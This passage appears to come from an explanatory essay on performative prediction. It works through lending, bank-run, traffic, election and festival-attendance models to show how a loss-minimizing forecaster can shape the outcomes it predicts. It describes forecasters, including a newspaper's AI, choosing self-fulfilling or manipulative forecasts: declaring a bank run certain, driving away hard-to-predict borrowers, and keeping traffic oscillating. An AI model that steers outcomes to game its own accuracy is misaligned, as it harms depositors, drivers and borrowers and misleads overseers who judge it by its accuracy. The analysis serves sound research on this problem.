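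Half of the applicants therefore default no matter which model the bank deploys, so the outcome variance is always 0.25. Defaulters don't become easier to recognise either. The response shifts every applicant by the same amount and so lowers every score equally. The bank can cancel this by raising the constant term in its model, provided that its training objective doesn't penalize that term. Its lowest possible loss is then the same as if nobody had responded (derived here). Miller and colleagues classify the simulator as a location family, in which deploying a model shifts the data without changing their spread.

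Influence on features can still harm people. In an example by Jin and colleagues, applicants count as qualified if their original feature is at least 0.5, and they can raise the feature to get past the model's threshold. Members of one group can raise it by a fifth of the threshold, but members of the other can raise it by only a hundredth. As the model adapts, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The model then classifies everyone in the first group correctly but only 88% of the second, because it rejects qualified people who couldn't raise their feature enough.

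The simulator holds the labels fixed by assumption, but someone who takes a second job to improve their score may really become more likely to repay. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the term outcome performativity for the opposite simplification, in which the features stay fixed and only the outcomes change. The two borrowers with a = 0.4 are an example.

### Influence on who borrows

A lender can also change the average outcome without changing anybody's risk. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which the lender sets interest rates according to predicted risk, and higher rates deter low-risk borrowers more than high-risk ones. Suppose 50 borrowers have a 10% chance of default and 50 have a 40% chance, for an average of 25%. If high rates drive away half of the low-risk borrowers, the average rises to 30%. A lender that had forecast 30% for the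 whole pool and set its rates accordingly would then be right.

Which borrowers leave the pool can affect the forecaster's loss even if it forecasts honestly for each borrower. The average expected loss in the original pool is 0.165. It rises to 0.19 if half of the low-risk borrowers leave and falls to 0.14 if half of the high-risk borrowers leave instead (calculated here), because the high-risk borrowers' outcomes are harder to predict. A forecaster that minimizes its average loss and can influence who borrows would therefore have an incentive to drive away people whose outcomes are uncertain.

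Jin and colleagues give an extreme example of a changing population, in which one group takes over. They call this polarization, but the term doesn't refer to individual outcomes moving towards 0 or 1. In their example, 70% of people have the value 1 and 30% have the value 0, and a model predicts one number for everyone. The best prediction is 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.09 for the majority and 0.49 for the minority. People tend to leave if the model serves their group badly, so the majority's share grows by a tenth of the difference in loss, from 70% to 74%. If the model is refitted to the current population each round, the majority reaches 99.8% after five rounds, and the minority disappears in the sixth (calculated here).

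The average loss falls from 0.21 to zero, although no individual's value changes. The model never accounts for its own influence, since each round of fitting treats the remaining people as given.

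## Bank runs: choosing among several self-fulfilling forecasts

The straight-line response in the lending examples has a single self-fulfilling forecast, at the baseline b. A curved response can have several, and a forecaster that can influence the outcome can then choose among futures in which it would be right. Bank runs are a standard example, because the same bank can survive or fail depending on which its depositors expect.

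### Why one bank can have two equilibria

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, traced bank runs to a mismatch between what banks promise and what they own. Depositors can withdraw at any time, but the bank has invested their money in projects that pay well only if nobody interrupts them.

A laboratory version of their model, used in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2020), shows how this works. With the amounts scaled up, ten people each deposit 100. The bank's investments double if it holds them to the end but return only their cost if it sells them early. The bank promises 154 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left after it has doubled. If everybody waits, each depositor gets 200, and one who withdrew alone would get only 154. If everybody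 withdraws, they get 100 each, and one who waited alone would get nothing. Each depositor does best by doing what the others do, so both outcomes are equilibria. The tipping point is at about three withdrawals out of ten.

The bank's investments are the same in both cases. Diamond and Dybvig write that the outcome could depend on almost anything that all depositors observe, including "a negative government forecast". But their model doesn't give the probability of a run after a particular forecast. To derive that probability, an economist would have to add assumptions about what depositors know and how noisy their information is. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which simulates depositors who communicate on social media, cautions that the resulting probability is only as credible as those assumptions.

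### Three self-fulfilling forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues skip this step and assume a curve. In their example, a newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take it into account when they decide whether to withdraw. The probability of a run is then

q(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

At 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 one of the brackets is zero, so these forecasts are self-fulfilling. For forecasts between 0.1 and 0.6, a run is less likely than the newspaper predicts. A forecast of 0.3, for example, leads to a probability of 0.246. For forecasts between 0.6 and 0.9, a run is more likely than predicted, and a forecast of 0.75 leads to a probability of 0.772. In the middle of the range, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the probability of a run by as much as 1.245 percentage points.

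Suppose first that the forecaster must choose one of the three self-fulfilling forecasts. Its expected squared loss is then the variance of the outcome, which is 0.09 at 0.1, 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.9. The forecaster therefore publishes either 0.1 or 0.9, which have the same expected loss.

The depositors do care which forecast comes true, since they get 200 each if everybody waits and 100 each if everybody runs. *Are Sunspots Learnable?* reports an experiment on a different kind of economy, which has a high-employment and a low-employment state, both self-fulfilling. Some participants earned money according to profits, which are higher in the high-employment state, so they had a reason to prefer that state, as the depositors prefer waiting. Others earned money according to the squared error of their forecasts, which gave them no such reason.

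Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best self-fulfilling forecast for a yes-or-no event is always the highest or the lowest one. Under squared loss, a self-fulfilling forecast p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which rises until p reaches one half and then falls. A self-fulfilling forecast between two others therefore has a higher loss than at least one of them, and the best is the one furthest from one half. The proof covers every strictly proper scoring rule. It also extends to events with more than two outcomes, where a self-fulfilling forecast that is a weighted average of others is never the best.

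They consider this a problem because the forecaster would choose which future to bring about by how predictable it is, even though its forecast of that future would be honest.

### When the forecaster can report anything

Now let the forecaster publish any probability. The table adds the best forecast on each side of the middle to the three self-fulfilling ones (calculated here, as are the other numbers for this curve):

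| Forecast p | Probability of a run q(p) | Error term | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 (best on the calm side) | 0.082 | 0.0026 | 0.0754 | 0.0780 |
| 0.100 (self-fulfilling) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 0.600 (self-fulfilling) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 0.900 (self-fulfilling) | 0.900 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 1.000 (best on the run side) | 0.946 | 0.0029 | 0.0511 | 0.0540 |

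There is no longer a tie for the lowest expected loss. The loss-minimizing forecaster announces that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. If it had announced a 10% chance instead, a run would have been 10% likely, and the forecaster's expected loss would have been only 0.036 higher.

Announcing that a run is certain is almost as accurate as the best forecast on the calm side. It overstates the probability of a run by 5.4 points, while the calm forecast understates it by 5.1 points. Because these errors are so close, nearly all of the difference between the two losses comes from the variance. About 19 out of 20 such announcements by the newspaper would come true.

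The run side gives the lower loss because the forecast has more influence there. The slope of the response is 0.64 at 0.9 but only 0.4 at 0.1. By the earlier slope formula, (1 − 2q)q′, the first percentage point of exaggeration lowers the loss by about 0.0051 at 0.9 and by about 0.0032 at 0.1. The response also flattens out more on the calm side. Its slope is only 0.11 at a forecast of 0.031, and lowering the forecast further would increase the error by more than it reduces the variance. On the run side, the slope is still 0.265 at a forecast of 1, so the forecaster raises its forecast all the way to 1.

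A straight line fitted to the curve at 0.1, with b = 0.1 and a = 0.4, gives a best forecast of 0 and a loss of 0.06, but the actual values are 0.031 and 0.078. A line fitted at 0.9 gives the right forecast, 1, but a loss of 0.036 instead of 0.054. Both lines overstate how much the forecaster can reduce its loss, because the forecast's influence on the outcome weakens towards the ends of the scale.

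Under squared loss, which never exceeds 1, the forecaster jumps to certainty. Logarithmic loss prevents this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster that predicts a run with certainty and is wrong has an infinite loss. On the run side, the best forecast is about 0.973, which makes a run 93.7% likely and has an expected loss of 0.252. On the calm side, the best forecast is about 0.055, with an expected loss of 0.301. Both losses are lower than the 0.325 at forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, and the forecaster again chooses the run.

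### Retraining and the starting point

A forecaster that retrains publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, and publishes that frequency next time. It does this without comparing the calm side with the run side. With enough data in each round, this amounts to repeatedly replacing p with q(p).

Near a self-fulfilling forecast, each round multiplies the distance from it by the slope of the response. The slopes are 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so small deviations from 0.1 or 0.9 shrink and small deviations from 0.6 grow. A forecaster that starts at 0.55 publishes 0.538 next, reaches 0.22 after ten rounds and settles at 0.1. One that starts at 0.65 reaches 0.83 after ten rounds and settles at 0.9. A forecaster would stay at 0.6 only if it started exactly there and had no sampling error.

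Kehrenberg and colleagues give a condition under which retraining always converges to a single stable point, but for squared loss the condition requires a slope below 1 everywhere, which this curve doesn't have. Strong influence can also cause the opposite problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that for some models, no single stable point may exist.

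Retraining can still end in a run, but not because runs are predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a forecaster trained this way may be safer for this reason. A newspaper that started from a low historical frequency of bank runs would settle at a forecast of 0.1.

The loss also has a dividing point, but it is at a forecast of 0.516 rather than 0.6. The loss rises as the forecast goes from 0.031 to 0.516, where it peaks at about 0.2504, and then falls until the forecast reaches 1. A forecaster that starts at 0.55 and adjusts its forecast in small steps that each lower its performative risk ends at 1, whereas retraining from the same start ends at 0.1. If the forecaster starts at 0.1, small steps take it only to 0.031. To find the better forecast at 1, it would have to try, or reason about, forecasts far from any it had published.

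### What depends on the curve

The victory of the run side depends on the numbers in this cubic. The next table changes one of them at a time. "Calm" and "run" refer to the two sides of the middle self-fulfilling forecast:

| Change to the cubic | Lowest loss, calm side | Lowest loss, run side | Best self-fulfilling forecast | Best of all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.054 | Tie | Run |
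| 1.5 becomes 0.75 | 0.041 | 0.027 | Tie | Run |
| 0.6 becomes 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.078 | Tie | Calm |
| 0.1 becomes 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.057 | Calm | Calm |
| 0.9 becomes 0.88 | 0.077 | 0.065 | Calm | Run |

Moving the middle point from 0.6 to 0.4 mirrors the original result. The forecaster now announces that there will certainly be no run, and the actual probability of a run is 5.4%. At exactly 0.5, the forecasts of a certain run and of no run tie.

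Moving the middle point up from 0.4 to 0.6 makes a loss-minimizing forecaster switch from announcing calm to announcing a run, even though the change seems to make the bank safer, since retraining then leads to calm from 60% of the range of starting points instead of 40%. In this family of curves, the response is steeper at an outer point if the middle point is closer to it, so a forecaster has more influence near the equilibrium that is easier to escape. I know of no reason why real depositors should behave this way, and a different curve through the same three points need not have this property.

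A rule requiring self-fulfilling forecasts could change which future the forecaster selects, as the last row of the table shows. With the upper point at 0.88, an honest run forecast has a variance of 0.1056, compared with 0.09 for an honest calm one, so a forecaster bound by the rule would publish the calm forecast of 0.1. Without the rule, it would announce that a run is certain.

Knowing the exact positions of the three self-fulfilling forecasts isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster will choose calm or a run. Suppose some depositors never read the newspaper, so the probability of a run follows the original cubic up to a forecast of 0.9 and then stays at 0.9. The self-fulfilling forecasts are still 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but raising the forecast above 0.9 no longer makes a run more likely. The lowest loss on the run side is then 0.09, so the forecaster chooses 0.031, on the calm side, where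 the loss is lower. The choice can therefore depend on how readers would respond to forecasts between 0.9 and 1, which the newspaper may never have published.

Banks and governments can also remove the run equilibrium. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank that knows how many people will need their money early can do this by announcing that it will stop paying out once a certain share of deposits has been withdrawn. Depositors who can wait then know that enough will be left for them. Deposit insurance works even if the number of people who need their money early is uncertain, because depositors who can wait gain nothing by joining a run, whatever the others do. If such a policy held the probability of a run at 10% regardless of the forecast, the newspaper would minimize its loss by publishing 0.1.

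### Random forecasts in the laboratory

The cubic assumes that a forecast can move depositors from one equilibrium to the other. Arifovic and Jiang (2014) tested whether it can in *Do Sunspots Matter?*. Groups of ten people played the depositors' game for 50 paid rounds. Before each round, everyone saw the same forecast of either many or few withdrawals. A computer generated the forecasts at random, as participants were told. In six practice rounds beforehand, the experimenters made the forecasts come true.

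The effect of forecasting many withdrawals rather than few depended on how many people had to wait for waiting to earn more than withdrawing. When 20% were enough, almost nobody withdrew after either forecast. When 90% had to wait, most people withdrew after both, with averages of 8.1 and 8.8 withdrawals out of ten. But when 70% had to wait, there were about five more withdrawals on average after a forecast of many than after a forecast of few. Four of the six groups at 70% followed the forecasts to the end, while the other two followed them at first and then settled on withdrawing.

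These results give a rough idea of what a loss-minimizing forecaster would have done. In the four groups that kept following the forecasts, the bank never ran out of money after a forecast of few withdrawals, but it did in 71% to 86% of rounds after a forecast of many. If the event is the bank running out of money, and the messages "many" and "few" count as forecasts of 1 and 0, always predicting few withdrawals would have had a loss of zero, compared with 0.14 to 0.29 for always predicting many (calculated here). Calm was the more predictable outcome in these groups, unlike in the cubic.

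In the two groups that drifted into running, by contrast, predicting a run would have had the lower loss. Their banks ran out of money in 86% of rounds after a forecast of many withdrawals, which gives a loss of 0.14 for predicting a run. After a forecast of few withdrawals, they ran out in 45% and 64% of rounds, which gives a loss of 0.45 or 0.64 for predicting calm. These averages mix early rounds, in which the forecasts still had an effect, with later ones in which people withdrew regardless of the forecast.

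Forecasts influenced larger groups less. Arifovic and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of 78 to 90 people, using the payoffs from the example with ten depositors. All eight large groups ended up running, though one followed the forecasts at first, until too few people switched back to waiting after a forecast of few withdrawals. Of twelve groups of ten with the same payoffs, five ended up running, five ended up waiting, and two ended up following the forecasts.

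Changing the payoffs had a much larger effect. When the bank promised 133 instead of 154 for early withdrawal, the tipping point rose from 30% to 50% withdrawals, and all ten groups, large and small, ended up waiting.

A newspaper with a good record might have more influence than a message that everyone knows to be random. Arifovic and Jiang mention a letter that Senator Charles Schumer made public in June 2008, questioning whether the bank IndyMac was viable. People later blamed the letter for a panic among IndyMac's depositors. The effect of such a warning is hard to separate from the effect of the weakness it describes. The laboratory forecasts contained no information about the bank, so any response to them came from what people expected each other to do.

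## Traffic: forecasts that defeat themselves, once and repeatedly

A forecast that a road will be clear can make the road fill up, whereas a forecast that a bank will fail makes failure more likely. Warnings can defeat themselves too. *Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem*, which deals with producing traffic messages from forecasts, describes a congestion warning that sends so many drivers to a smaller parallel road that the first road stays clear. Traffic is then worse overall than without the warning.

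Traffic engineers call route guidance "consistent" if the forecasts behind it still hold after drivers have reacted to it (Bottom, *Consistent anticipatory route guidance*, thesis, 2000). This is the condition for a self-fulfilling forecast, q(p) = p.

### One forecast about two roads

Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability p that road A will be less busy than road B. The higher p is, the more drivers choose A, and the less likely A is to be the less busy road. Tsoy and colleagues describe this response with a negative a:

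q(p) − 1/2 = a(p − 1/2) + (1 − |a|)(b − 1/2).

Rearranging gives q(p) = |a|(1 − p) + (1 − |a|)b. This is now a weighted average of the baseline and 1 − p, instead of the baseline and p, so publishing the baseline as the forecast no longer leaves the probability at the baseline.

Take b = 0.8 and a = −0.4, which gives q(p) = 0.88 − 0.4p. If the service had no influence, A would be the less busy road 80% of the time. The table shows what happens after different forecasts (calculated here):

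| Published forecast p | Resulting probability q(p) | Error term | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.3600 | 0.1600 | 0.5200 |
| 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.0324 | 0.2176 | 0.2500 |
| 0.600 (loss-minimizing) | 0.640 | 0.0016 | 0.2304 | 0.2320 |
| 0.629 (self-fulfilling) | 0.629 | 0 | 0.2335 | 0.2335 |
| 0.800 (baseline) | 0.560 | 0.0576 | 0.2464 | 0.3040 |

A service that ignored its influence would publish 0.8 and draw so many drivers to A that A would be the less busy road only 56% of the time. Its loss would be 0.304, higher than the 0.25 it would get by always publishing 0.5.

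The loss-minimizing service publishes 60% for something that will happen 64% of the time. It understates the probability because each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the probability by 0.4 points, towards one half, where the variance is greatest. Lowering p by one point from the self-fulfilling forecast reduces the variance by about 0.001 and adds about 0.0002 to the error. The traffic service understates likely events, unlike the lender, but both push the probability of the outcome away from one half.

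Bringing the variance back to 0.16, its level without the service's influence, would increase the service's loss. To make A the less busy road 80% of the time, it would have to publish a forecast of 20%, which would give it a loss of 0.52. Unlike the lender, which made outcomes more predictable than they would have been without its influence, the traffic service only limits the unpredictability that its own forecasts create.

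A single forecast also never jumps to 0 or 1 in this model. The best forecast is

p* − 1/2 = (1 − |a|)(b − 1/2)/(1 + 2|a|),

which is always closer to one half than the baseline is, and gets closer as the influence grows. With b = 0.8 and a = −0.8, for example, it is 0.523.

An even spread of traffic is probably good for drivers, but the service's loss doesn't reward it. Of the last three forecasts in the table, 0.8 comes closest to making the two roads equally likely to be the less busy one, and it has the highest loss. The loss-minimizing forecast leaves the roads least balanced.

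A self-fulfilling forecast is correct only for people whose behaviour it has already influenced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes this problem for forecasts of hospital readmission, where a model retrained on the results of successful preventive care can underestimate the risk of later patients who don't receive that care. Similarly, the 62.9% forecast would be too low on a day when the traffic service was down and A went back to 80%.

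### Forecasts that make an election closer

In the traffic model, even a forecast of one half lowers the probability of the outcome from 0.8 to 0.68. Chan's second model, called reversion, gives such a noncommittal forecast no effect, and only confident forecasts change the outcome. In Chan's example, a forecast that a candidate is nearly certain to win leads some of that candidate's supporters to stay at home, so the result is closer.

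The strength of this effect is w = 4(p − 1/2)², which is 0 for a forecast of one half and 1 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The resulting probability is

q(p) = w/2 + (1 − w)b.

A forecast of one half leaves the candidate's chance at b, and a forecast of certain victory moves it to one half. The formula fits the story only if the forecast favours the candidate who is ahead. If the forecast wrongly declared the trailing candidate certain to win, that candidate's supporters would stay at home and the leader's chance should rise, but in the formula it falls to one half. This doesn't affect the example below, because such forecasts have a high loss.

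With b = 0.8 and no audits, the model gives these values (calculated here):

| Published forecast p | Resulting probability q(p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.681 (loss-minimizing) | 0.760 | 0.1884 |
| 0.734 (self-fulfilling) | 0.734 | 0.1952 |
| 0.800 (baseline) | 0.692 | 0.2248 |

The loss-minimizing forecaster understates the leader's chance by about 8 points, twice the gap in the traffic example. Near the self-fulfilling forecast, each additional point of confidence lowers the leader's chance by 0.56 points. Understating the chance therefore keeps it further from 50%, and also weakens the forecaster's influence, which grows with confidence.

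In Chan's simulations of reversion, the best forecast is less extreme than the original probability under three common scoring rules. Chan also proves that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, publishing the original probability is never optimal unless that probability is 0, one half or 1.

But publishing the original probability is a questionable goal here, because victory would follow an announced 80% only 69% of the time. Chan's audits still push the forecast towards that probability. Suppose the expected fine is c times the squared deviation from the original probability. At c = 2, the forecaster publishes exactly the self-fulfilling forecast, whatever the baseline (derived here). A higher fine makes the forecast overconfident, so an auditor who wanted the published number to be correct would have to avoid punishing deviations too severely.

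### Slow and rapid deployment

A traffic service publishes a new forecast every day or every few minutes, so the timing of drivers' reactions matters. Here p_t is the forecast in period t, and q_t is the probability that A is the less busy road in that period.

Under slow deployment, drivers react before the service measures its loss, so q_t depends on p_t, as with the single forecast above. Under rapid deployment, they react only in the next period, so q_t depends on p_{t−1}.

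If traffic has no inertia, so that today's traffic doesn't otherwise depend on yesterday's, repeating the forecast under slow deployment changes nothing. Each day is a separate problem, and the service publishes 0.60 every time. Inertia links the days, but the service still misstates the probability. Suppose half of the baseline's weight goes to yesterday's probability instead, so that q_t = 0.4(1 − p_t) + 0.3q_{t−1} + 0.3 × 0.8, and the service weights each day's loss at 90% of the previous day's. According to the formulas of Tsoy and colleagues, it eventually publishes 56.1% for an event that happens 59.4% of the time (calculated here).

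Under rapid deployment, the service has a reason to misstate only if another forecast will follow. With two forecasts, the second should therefore be honest. If both days have equal weight, the best first forecast, from the two-period result of Tsoy and colleagues, is

p₁ = q₁ + a(q₂ − 1/2),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The service misstates the first forecast in whichever direction moves the second day's probability further from one half.

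The next table uses b = 0.8 again and assumes that traffic starts at this baseline (calculated here):

| Influence and first forecast | Probability on day 2 | Loss on day 1 | Loss on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.4, honest 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.1600 | 0.2464 | 0.4064 |
| a = −0.4, best 0.771 | 0.571 | 0.1608 | 0.2449 | 0.4057 |
| a = −0.8, honest 0.800 | 0.320 | 0.1600 | 0.2176 | 0.3776 |
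| a = −0.8, best 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.2000 | 0.1344 | 0.3344 |

With the weaker influence, the service slightly understates A's chance on the first day so that fewer drivers switch to A. This raises the first loss by 0.0008 but lowers the second by 0.0015.

With the stronger influence, the service instead overstates the chance that A will be the less busy road. Even an honest first forecast would attract enough drivers to make A the busier road on 68% of second days. Attracting more drivers makes the second day more predictable, so the service announces that A is certain to be the less busy road. The next day, A is the busier road with a probability of 84%, and the service forecasts that probability. If traffic starts at the baseline, the change from understating to overstating comes at a = −1/2.

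### Traffic that keeps swinging

A service with no final period always has a reason to consider how today's forecast will affect tomorrow's traffic. Tsoy and colleagues find that if this influence is weak, the forecasts settle but remain biased. With b = 0.8, a = −0.4, rapid deployment and no inertia, a service that gives each day 90% of the weight of the day before would eventually forecast 60.2% when the true probability was 63.9% (calculated here from their formula). A service that published the current probability every day would settle at an unbiased forecast of 62.9%.

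If the influence is strong and negative, the probability doesn't settle. It alternates between two values that follow extreme forecasts. The simplest example has a = −0.8 and b = 1/2, again with rapid deployment and no inertia. A forecast of 1 makes A the less busy road with a probability of only 0.1 the next day, while a forecast of 0 raises it to 0.9. Suppose the service published a forecast of 1 the day before the table starts (calculated here):

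| Day | Probability that A is less busy | Published forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 |

Traffic swings back and forth from day to day, but it is predictable on each day. Each day's forecast is nearly right about that day and sets up the opposite result for the next. The daily loss of 0.10 consists of 0.01 of error and 0.09 of variance. A service that published one half every day would have no error, because each road would be less busy than the other on half the days, but its loss would be 0.25.

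If the roads are evenly balanced, starting the swings with a forecast of 1 raises that day's loss from 0.25 to 0.50. Each following day's loss is 0.15 lower than it would have been with balanced roads, so the service's total loss is lower by the end of the third day. A service that planned only two days ahead would keep the roads balanced (both results are calculated here).

The swings also reduce the average loss only if the influence is strong enough. Alternating between 0 and 1 has an average loss of (1 − |a|)/2, which is below the steady forecast's 0.25 only if |a| is greater than one half. At a = −0.4 it is 0.30, so a steady forecast is better. By contrast, misstating a single forecast under slow deployment reduced the loss by only 0.0015 at a = −0.4, and with b = 1/2 it would not reduce the loss at any negative a.

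A driver who relied on these forecasts would do badly. The day 2 forecast of 1 is correct for that day 90% of the time, but drivers respond to it on day 3, when A is the busier road 90% of the time. The service's loss doesn't include this effect, because it compares each forecast with traffic that the forecast hasn't yet affected.

### Swings with other causes

Oscillating traffic isn't enough to show that a forecaster is minimizing its loss in this way. Suppose a service retrains daily by publishing the current probability, with the same a = −0.8 and b = 1/2. Starting from 0.9, it publishes 0.9, 0.18, 0.756, 0.295 and 0.664. These forecasts also swing, but each swing is 80% as large as the last, so they approach one half.

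*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that, for a linear response, retraining settles from any starting point exactly when the size of the influence is less than 1 + δ, where δ ≥ 0 is the strength of a penalty on large predictions. Without a penalty, the limit is 1, so for any a between −1/2 and −1, retraining would bring the roads in this example into balance, while a forecaster that minimizes its loss over a long horizon would keep traffic swinging between them.

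The penalty in Hardt's model makes retraining more stable, but it also changes the forecast at which retraining settles. In the earlier example with b = 0.8 and a = −0.4, penalizing the forecast's squared distance from one half with δ = 0.4 moves that forecast from 0.629 to 0.60. The new value is exactly the loss-minimizing forecast for slow deployment, even though retraining ignores the forecast's influence on the outcome (calculated here).

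Hardt also shows that three consecutive forecasts are enough to calculate the influence if the response is a fixed straight line and sampling error is negligible. In the sequence above, the forecast first falls by 0.72 and then rises by 0.576, so the ratio of the second change to the first is −0.8. A service could use this number to go directly to the self-fulfilling forecast of one half, or to work out that alternating between 0 and 1 would give it a lower loss.

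Real drivers may react too strongly for traffic to settle by itself. Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, warn that giving drivers raw travel delays can amplify fluctuations. In their model, cars arrive at a constant rate and spread over parallel roads, and a parameter η measures how strongly drivers respond to the information. If η is zero, drivers ignore the information and spread out evenly, and as η grows, more of them choose whichever road appears fastest.

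Garjani and colleagues prove that traffic returns to a single equilibrium after small disturbances if the published information doesn't react too steeply to the number of cars on a road. The maximum steepness their condition allows is inversely proportional to both the rate at which cars arrive and η, how strongly drivers respond, so doubling either one halves it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so traffic that violates it may still be stable.

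This kind of instability comes from how drivers react to information, whether or not the forecaster gains from it. Garjani and colleagues aim to reduce total travel time through the information they publish, and in a numerical example they do so while keeping that information credible. A service with that goal would have no reason to prefer predictable swings to a steady balance.

### Whether drivers benefit

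Tsoy and colleagues say that training methods that account for a model's influence often produce larger biases and shift the outcome more than standard training does. Slow deployment with negative feedback is an exception for shifts. In the first traffic example, the loss-minimizing forecast moves the probability 16 points from its baseline, compared with 17 for the self-fulfilling forecast and 24 for a forecast equal to the baseline.

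They discuss the two roads as a case study and are cautious about what is good for drivers. They write that a biased forecast is probably undesirable because it leads some drivers to choose the worse road, but that a shift may be good or bad. Under slow deployment, drivers use the roads more equally than they would if the forecast had no influence, which seems desirable. The same is true under rapid deployment if the influence is weak, but if it is strong, usage oscillates between the roads, which they say may be undesirable.

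It is hard to be more definite with this model because its outcome records only which road is less busy, not by how much. A probability of one half could mean that both roads always carry nearly the same traffic, or that a random one is jammed every day. Drivers' travel times would differ between these two cases even though the forecaster's loss would be the same.

The limits that Tsoy and colleagues list for their work include the restriction to yes-or-no outcomes and the assumption of a straight-line response. That assumption is hardest to justify when the forecast's influence is strong, as it must be for the oscillation to occur. The model also assumes that drivers keep responding in the same way. Drivers who kept ending up on the busier road would probably stop following the forecasts, which would weaken the influence that made the swings worthwhile for the service.

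## Location-scale models: when the forecast moves the centre, the spread or both

The probability of a yes-or-no event also determines its variance. A numerical outcome, such as a price or a vote margin, has a centre and a spread, and a forecast can move either one without the other.

In the simplest model of this, both change in a straight line. Write θ for the forecast, which is now a number on the same scale as the outcome z. Then

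z = (m₀ + m₁θ) + (s₀ + s₁θ)ξ,

where ξ is a random term with mean 0 and variance 1. The first bracket is the mean of the outcome, and the second, as long as it is positive, is its standard deviation. So m₁ measures how strongly the forecast moves the centre, and s₁ how strongly it moves the spread. Distributions that differ only in these two respects form a location-scale family. Miller and colleagues study a general version in which θ and z can each be a list of numbers.

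The forecast misses the mean by (1 − m₁)θ − m₀, so the expected squared loss is

L(θ) = (m₀ − (1 − m₁)θ)² + (s₀ + s₁θ)².

The first square is the error term and the second is the variance term. The stable forecast makes the error term zero, which happens at θ = m₀/(1 − m₁) if m₁ isn't 1. To find the loss-minimizing forecast, set the slope of L to zero:

−2(1 − m₁)(m₀ − (1 − m₁)θ) + 2s₁(s₀ + s₁θ) = 0.

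Solving for θ gives

θ* = [(1 − m₁)m₀ − s₀s₁] / [(1 − m₁)² + s₁²].

### A festival that forecasts its own attendance

Suppose a festival publishes a forecast of its attendance, in thousands. A higher forecast attracts more visitors. It also leads more of them to book in advance, so attendance depends less on the weather. Let m₀ = 6, m₁ = 0.4, s₀ = 4 and s₁ = −0.2. Each extra thousand in the forecast then adds 400 visitors on average and takes 200 off the standard deviation (the numbers for this example are invented, and all results from them are calculated here):

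| Forecast θ | Mean attendance | Standard deviation | Error term | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (stable) | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 11 (loss-minimizing) | 10.4 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 3.24 | 3.60 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 1.44 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 0 | 36.00 | 0 | 36.00 |

The loss-minimizing forecaster announces 11,000 visitors when it expects 10,400. A forecast of 20,000 would remove all uncertainty about attendance, but it would be 6,000 too high.

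Suppose instead that higher forecasts attract casual visitors who stay at home when it rains, so that s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 0.2. The stable forecast is again 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The best forecast is now 9, which leads to a mean attendance of 9,600 and the same loss of 3.6. With yes-or-no events, the forecaster always reduced its loss by moving the probability away from one half. Here no level of attendance is inherently easier to predict, and whether a higher or lower forecast reduces the loss depends only on the sign of s₁.

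Substituting θ* back into L shows how much the forecaster gains. If σ is the standard deviation at the stable forecast, the lowest possible loss is

σ²(1 − m₁)² / [(1 − m₁)² + s₁²].

In the festival example, this is 4 × 0.36/0.40 = 3.6, so misstating the forecast lowers the loss by 10%. The saving depends on how s₁ compares with 1 − m₁, which is the rate at which the forecast pulls away from the mean as it rises. The next table varies m₁ and keeps s₁ at −0.2. It also adjusts m₀ so that the stable forecast is always 10, with a standard deviation of 2 and a loss of 4:

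| m₁ | Best forecast | Mean attendance | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 10.20 | 9.92 | 1.96 | 3.92 |
| 0 | 10.38 | 10.00 | 1.92 | 3.85 |
| 0.4 | 11.00 | 10.40 | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 14.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 18.00 | 17.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The forecaster exaggerates little if attendance moves against the forecast, as traffic did, because exaggeration then adds a lot to its prediction loss. The added loss is small if attendance follows the forecast closely, because the predicted visitors do come.

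The gap between forecast and mean doesn't reliably show how far the forecaster has moved the outcome. The gap is 1.0 at m₁ = 0.8 and only 0.8 at m₁ = 0.9, yet the forecaster has moved mean attendance by 4,000 in the first case and 7,200 in the second. Someone who checked only how close forecasts were to attendance would rate the more manipulative forecaster as more accurate.

### Moving only the centre

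If s₁ = 0 and m₁ isn't 1, the variance term is s₀² for every forecast. The stable forecast then also minimizes the loss, however strongly it moves the mean. This was the case in the earlier example of a company whose sales forecast raised average sales without changing their variance.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an election's final margin from information such as past polling averages. Predicting a large margin can dissuade people from voting. They write the margin as the sum of a function of that information, a shift that is linear in the model's parameters, and noise that the model doesn't affect.

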